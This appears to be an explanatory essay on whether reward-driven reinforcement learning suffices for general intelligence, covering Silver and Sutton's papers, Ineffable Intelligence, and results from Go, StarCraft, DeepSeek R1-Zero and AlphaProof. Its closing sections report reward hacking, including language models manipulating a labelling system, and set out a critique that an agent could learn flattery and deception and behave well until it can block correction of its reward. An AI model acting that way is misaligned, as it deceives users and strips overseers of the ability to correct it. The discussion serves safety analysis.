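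"Reward Is Enough" uses as its main example a squirrel that acts to avoid hunger. To eat through the winter, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose hiding places, remember them, and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal its store. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because getting food requires all of them.

### The argument step by step

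1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals, and a reward can express a goal as a number to maximise over time.
2. In an environment as complex as the natural world, earning a lot of reward takes many abilities, including perception, memory, language and skill in dealing with others.
3. So whatever earns as much reward as possible there must have those abilities.
4. A powerful agent that learns by trial and error would, in practice, learn to earn a lot of reward.
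5. So such an agent would develop general intelligence if someone put it in a rich enough environment.

The first half of this is close to true by definition. If a job can't be done well without memory, anything that does it well has memory. The claim that learning would produce such an agent is much stronger, and Silver and colleagues present it as a separate conjecture.

The Pong agents that followed the opponent's paddle never learned to track the ball because the game didn't require it. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that agents learn the abilities their environment requires. Silver and colleagues think the natural world requires so many abilities that almost any reward would be enough to produce general intelligence. An agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help, and eventually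 set up a company to collect them.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim in *Reward Is Enough* so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that the paper repeats it instead of giving specific evidence. The second criticism is slightly unfair, since the paper describes how AlphaZero learned about openings, king safety and how to play when ahead, using only a reward that was zero until the end of the game and then +1 or −1. But every example comes from a narrow task. The claim is also hard to test, because whenever an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can say that its environment was too poor or its algorithm too weak.

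"Reward is enough" claims less than its title suggests in one respect. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need knowledge it didn't get from its own experience. A newborn gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies such knowledge in animals, and designers can supply it in machines. Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough as a goal but leave open what the agent knows when it starts, so their argument is compatible with an agent first trained on text from the internet.

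### Goals that one number may not capture

The argument relies on an older idea called the reward hypothesis. In Sutton and Michael Littman's wording, given in Precup's lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022), all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, proved that no reward can capture some simple tasks if it may depend only on the present situation and action. Suppose a robot paints the left half of a sign in the morning and the right half in the afternoon, each in red or blue, and its owner wants the halves to match. The reward can differ for each half and colour, giving four values. The totals for an all-red sign and an all-blue sign add up to the sum of these four values, and so do the totals for the two mismatched signs. No choice of values can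 therefore give both matching signs a higher total than both mismatched ones.

The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the finished sign. Silver and colleagues define an environment as something that may respond to everything that has happened so far, so this example doesn't refute their version of the claim.

Peter Vamplew and other researchers object that many goals consist of several measures that conflict, so they would give the agent its reward as a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single number. They argue this in a journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, and in a shorter essay, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022).

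Suppose a delivery robot has three ways of working. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the careful one scores 0 and 10, and the balanced one scores 4 and 4. Most owners would choose the balanced one, but no weighted sum of speed and safety ranks it first. With weights of one half, the fast and careful ways each get 5 and the balanced one gets 4, and unequal weights raise one of the other two above 5. A single number can still express the owner's preference, for example if the robot's reward at the end of the job is the lower of the two scores. The example therefore rules out a weighted sum as the reward but does not refute the hypothesis.

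A more practical problem is that someone has to fix the trade-off between goals such as speed and safety before training. If the owner later cares more about safety, an agent that kept separate estimates for each can reweight them immediately, while an agent that learned only the combined score has to learn again. Lake and colleagues made much the same criticism of a DQN that could play Frostbite only for points.

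### How long learning would take

Even if reward can express any goal, the agent might never achieve that goal. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

An agent can have a clearly defined reward and still be unable to learn a task in a practical amount of time. Suppose a safe opens only with the right 12-digit code, and the agent earns a reward only when it opens. Trying every code at one per second would take about 32,000 years, and no learning algorithm can do better than guessing, because a wrong code gives no clue about the right one. Evolution did produce human intelligence by selecting for reproductive success, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so it is weak evidence about whether a company could repeat the process.

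The paper's reply is that an effective agent doesn't have to learn from the reward alone. It can also predict what it will see next, build a model of its surroundings, and watch other agents. EfficientZero, for example, learns from predicting the next frame as well as from reward. The reply is reasonable, but if the reward sets the goal and most of the knowledge comes from elsewhere, the important question becomes where that knowledge comes from.

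### The Era of Experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI agents should learn mostly from their own experience. In what they call the "era of simulation", programs such as AlphaZero discovered their own knowledge, but only in closed problems with clear scores. In the "era of human data", language models became general by learning from text but lost much of the ability to discover things. The next era is supposed to combine the generality of language models with the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge for themselves.

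They expect four changes, one of which is that agents will have a continuous stream of experience. A language model typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health assistant connected to someone's fitness tracker could instead follow their sleep and exercise for months, and give advice whose benefits appear only much later.

Agents will also act in the world more directly than chatbots, which mostly exchange text with users. They will run code, use a computer as people do, and operate instruments such as a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

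The third change concerns rewards. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of whether an answer is good. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", because the rater decides before seeing the answer's results. An expert who marks a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, whereas someone who bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty is providing a grounded reward. An agent trained on prejudgement can't learn that its raters are wrong. If human experts had rated AlphaGo's moves one by one, many would have marked move 37 as a mistake.

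Finally, agents will reason in ways that don't imitate people. Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the best medium for thought. They also worry that an agent trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and further reflection on the same texts would not have corrected it. People got past such ideas by making predictions and testing them. An agent could do the same by using a world model to predict, for example, how a user's heart rate will change if the agent recommends a gym, and improving the model whenever the prediction is wrong.

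Much of this has held up. By December 2026, agents were routinely running code and operating computers, and the models that solved famous problems in mathematics had practised on tasks with checkable answers, which provide grounded rewards. GPT-6 Astra uses a private shorthand for ARC-AGI-3 games, a small step away from ordinary human language.

One of the paper's main claims is that methods centred on human data impose a ceiling, so that agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This claim has done badly, since models that began with human text have since proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove. Silver and Sutton could answer that reinforcement learning took the models past this ceiling. That may well be right, but human data was still a useful way to start and didn't stop the agents from going further. The continuous stream of experience is the part of the vision furthest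 from reality, since most agents still work with fixed weights.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) ranks training methods by how much human involvement they need to keep going. At the bottom, a person supplies an answer or judgement for every training example. Higher up, the reward no longer depends on human evaluation, and higher still, people no longer design the experience either. The ranking doesn't depend on whether the model originally learned from human data, so a language model that improves by setting itself programming puzzles can rank high even though it was first trained on millions of books.

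### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver wants to remove the human starting point as well. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. The British government invested through its Sovereign AI fund.

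The company aims to build a "superlearner" that finds out everything for itself, from basic movements to scientific discoveries. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pretraining, human data or imitation. Sequoia, their employer, co-led the funding round, so the page is partly an advertisement, but Silver's own statements agree with it. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

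This is stricter than the Era of Experience paper, whose leading example, AlphaProof, starts from human proofs, and stricter than Javed's position, which allows pretraining. The superlearners are meant to learn in simulated environments, but Silver and Sutton wrote that earlier agents of this type never crossed the gap from simulation to reality. The company will have to build simulations much richer than a board game or find another way to transfer what the agents learn to the real world.

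The people it has hired know the difficulties. Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL's machine-made learning rule, will run reinforcement learning there. Lasse Espeholt led the work on IMPALA, the agent that held up best in the altered Atari games. Oh, Wojciech Czarnecki and Chris Apps worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

Ineffable Intelligence had no results to judge by late 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, noted in September that the company had no product. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, found no papers as of 14 November, and nothing technical on the company's website beyond an introductory note from January. It estimates that the first technical publication will most likely appear around November 2027. Silver is more optimistic, and FutureSearch reports that he predicts "extremely strong evidence" by about October 2027.

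### Three rival routes

Most large AI companies pretrain a model on human data and then improve it by reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still think language models can go a long way. The main argument for this approach is that a model trained on text about cooking, law and physics can start on a task in any of these fields, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve. Silver objects, in Constantin's summary, that such models only recombine what people have already written. This objection looks weaker after 2026, although many of the new proofs may still be recombinations.

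A different approach is to build in the concepts that people seem to start with, such as objects and goals. Lake and colleagues argued for this, and the EMPA agent showed that it can make learning very fast in games that the agent's description language covers. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument against building in human knowledge. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision made quick progress this way, but were then overtaken by general methods that used much more computation. The essay supports learning over hand-coding, but it doesn't clearly favour learning from reward over learning from text. Pretraining a language model is also a general method that uses a lot of computation, and most of the models that Csaba and colleagues tested discovered games in a more human way than EMPA did, with no hand-coded concepts.

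Other researchers expect most of intelligence to come from prediction. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, has compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. He argues that an agent has far more information to learn from when it predicts what it will see than when it learns only from rewards. In the two-hour Atari test, for example, an agent receives 100,000 rewards, most of them zero, but sees about 700 million pixels, even after the program has shrunk the screen.

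Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is the clearest test of this idea on robots. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict missing parts in a compressed form, then on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. When a person supplies a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of different movements and chooses those whose results best match the picture. Without further training, it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories it hadn't seen, though it failed in a substantial minority of attempts.

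Silver and colleagues had objected that prediction alone gives an agent no reason to choose one action over another. V-JEPA 2 supports this objection, because the robot does nothing until someone supplies a picture of the goal, and closeness to that picture then works as a reward. But the reward contributed almost nothing to the system's knowledge of how objects move. The same is true of a pretrained language model, which learned by predicting the next word. Both systems acquire knowledge through prediction and use some kind of score to direct its use.

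### Go and StarCraft, with and without human games

The best evidence on whether agents need human data comes from attempts to build systems without it. Go is the strongest case for leaving it out. After three days of self-play without human games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with raising the program's rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000.

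That overstates the harm done by human data. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, found that a better type of neural network added over 600 rating points, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because it used the same kind of network and learning method but started with human games and some hand-made inputs. It was rated 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training, and lost to it by 11 games to 89.

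So starting from scratch did no harm in Go and probably helped. In another test, the DeepMind team trained a copy of the network only to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The same method also learned chess and shogi. All three games have exact rules that the program can simulate. Every finished game also has a result, even when both players move at random, so the learner gets useful rewards from the beginning.

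StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time, gives no such help. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and it has to collect materials, put up buildings and train soldiers before it can win a fight. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 human games, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Its developers then trained a large group of agents against one another, and the best ranked above 99.8% of players.

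This later stage still used human games. The training penalised an agent for straying too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following the opening of a particular human game. Agents trained without human data were much weaker, and the developers described its use as critical. Human data kept the agents trying varied, sensible strategies that random exploration would almost never have found. AlphaStar's skill did not extend beyond StarCraft, and it needed separate agents for the three armies a player can choose.

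This is awkward for Ineffable, since four of its seven leaders, including Silver, built AlphaStar. But the experiment is from 2019. It shows that the methods of that time needed human games, and the company's purpose is to find better methods.

### Games where the other players are human

In some settings, human data does more than speed up learning. Two agents that learn to drive by practising only with each other will settle on one side of the road. If they settle on the left, then however skilful they are, they will be dangerous in France, where people drive on the right.

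Anton Bakhtin and colleagues found this problem in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). They trained an agent to play the silent version of the board game Diplomacy without using any human games. It beat human experts in a two-player variant. In the full seven-player game, where success depends on tacit cooperation, it settled on strategies that were incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. More self-play wouldn't have fixed this, because an agent can't learn which conventions people use by playing only against itself.

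The same applies to language, which Huang and Lin hope a superlearner will rediscover. A group of agents might well invent an efficient language, but it wouldn't be English, and they would still have to learn from people to talk to them. Silver and Sutton count people as part of the agent's environment, so an agent could pick up human conventions from experience. But it would again be learning from human behaviour, only more slowly.

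### Mathematics and reasoning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero, often described as learning without human data, learned to reason by trying problems in mathematics and programming. A program rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format, and it received no examples of good reasoning. Its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then made R1, which was first trained on a few thousand worked solutions and then went through further rounds of training.

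| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1-Zero's written reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added the worked solutions. The readable version did no better on science questions, and its large lead in programming may come as much from the extra training as from the solutions. Human demonstrations of reasoning were evidently not essential.

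However, the "zero" in R1-Zero refers only to the absence of demonstrations. The underlying model had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly human writing, so it had learned algebra and English before its first reward. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek on the power of simply providing the right incentives, but a network with random weights and the same incentives would have produced gibberish and received no reward. The result does generalize more widely than the game results, extending to science questions quite unlike the mathematics and code in training.

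AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, had stricter feedback because it writes proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and generated a hundred million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with another program that solved the geometry problem, it scored enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students have nine hours for all six problems.

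The human contribution was larger than the ratio of a thousand to one suggests. AlphaProof combines the AlphaZero method with a pretrained language model, and most of its practice problems were machine translations of about a million problems that people had written. Its skill covers whatever someone can state in Lean, which includes a very large part of mathematics but very little else.

Minimo, which invented its own problems in small areas of mathematics, started from random weights. It remains the closest thing in mathematics to what Ineffable has in mind. The gap between its textbook theorems and AlphaProof's Olympiad problems gives some idea of how much AlphaProof gained from its pretrained model and the million human problems. But AlphaProof also used far more computing power, so nobody can say how much of that gap a bigger Minimo would close.

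### Choosing the reward

A win in Go is exactly what the designers want, and so is a proof that Lean accepts. Most goals have no such exact measure, which leaves room for reward hacking.

Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter and learns to push things under the table. They also describe real cases, including a game-playing program that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. Designers can usually fix such a reward once they notice the trick, but a more capable agent finds tricks that are harder to notice.

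Grounded rewards don't remove this problem. They protect an agent from a rater's ignorance, but the agent can then exploit the weaknesses of a measuring device. The health assistant would be optimising heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. It could raise the step count without making its user any healthier, for example by persuading the user to attach the tracker to a dog.

Dharna and colleagues argue that pretraining on internet-scale data hasn't stopped agents from cheating and can make the problem worse. They cite language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their own performance look better. Even rare cheating would matter for an agent that works alone for months. An agent that cheated on 1% of its tasks, independently each time, would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

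Silver and Sutton propose a two-level remedy, in which a neural network combines measurements from the world into a reward suited to the user's goal, and the user's feedback keeps adjusting that network. In the dog example, the user would complain and the network would learn to give less weight to steps. By the same reasoning, they argue, signs of human concern would change the reward long before an AI turned the whole Earth into paperclips, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment.

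A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), appeared within weeks on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its main objection is that user satisfaction is one more measure that an agent can game. An agent that learns by trial and error to make people report satisfaction will discover flattery and deception if they work, and will have no reason to care about the people themselves. The essay also argues that correcting the reward after each failure works only while the agent is too weak to prevent the correction. An agent that is good at planning could see a change to its reward as an obstacle to its current goals, and behave well until nobody can make the change.

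Silver and Sutton had already conceded part of this in their paper. They write that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that non-human reasoning may be harder to interpret. They compare their scheme to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. The comparison helps the critics as much as it helps Silver and Sutton, because that process works between people of roughly equal ability who mostly share a basic concern for others. It is much less reassuring about an agent that can outplan its supervisor.

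The strongest evidence for the critics would be an agent that games its users' feedback while the correction process is running, and the evidence for the other side would be a process that still catches such attempts as agents get more capable. Companies could test this now with agents of different strengths. People who know what the agent actually did would have to judge the results, because the agent might be manipulating the users' satisfaction scores.

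Silver and Sutton also expect the physical world to slow AI progress. An AI that designs a new drug still has to wait for the trials, which gives people time to notice problems. This delay is a safeguard when an agent learns from patients or robots, but it would do little to slow an agent that learns in simulation. XLand's agents went through 845 years of simulated play, and Ineffable intends to train its superlearners in simulation too.
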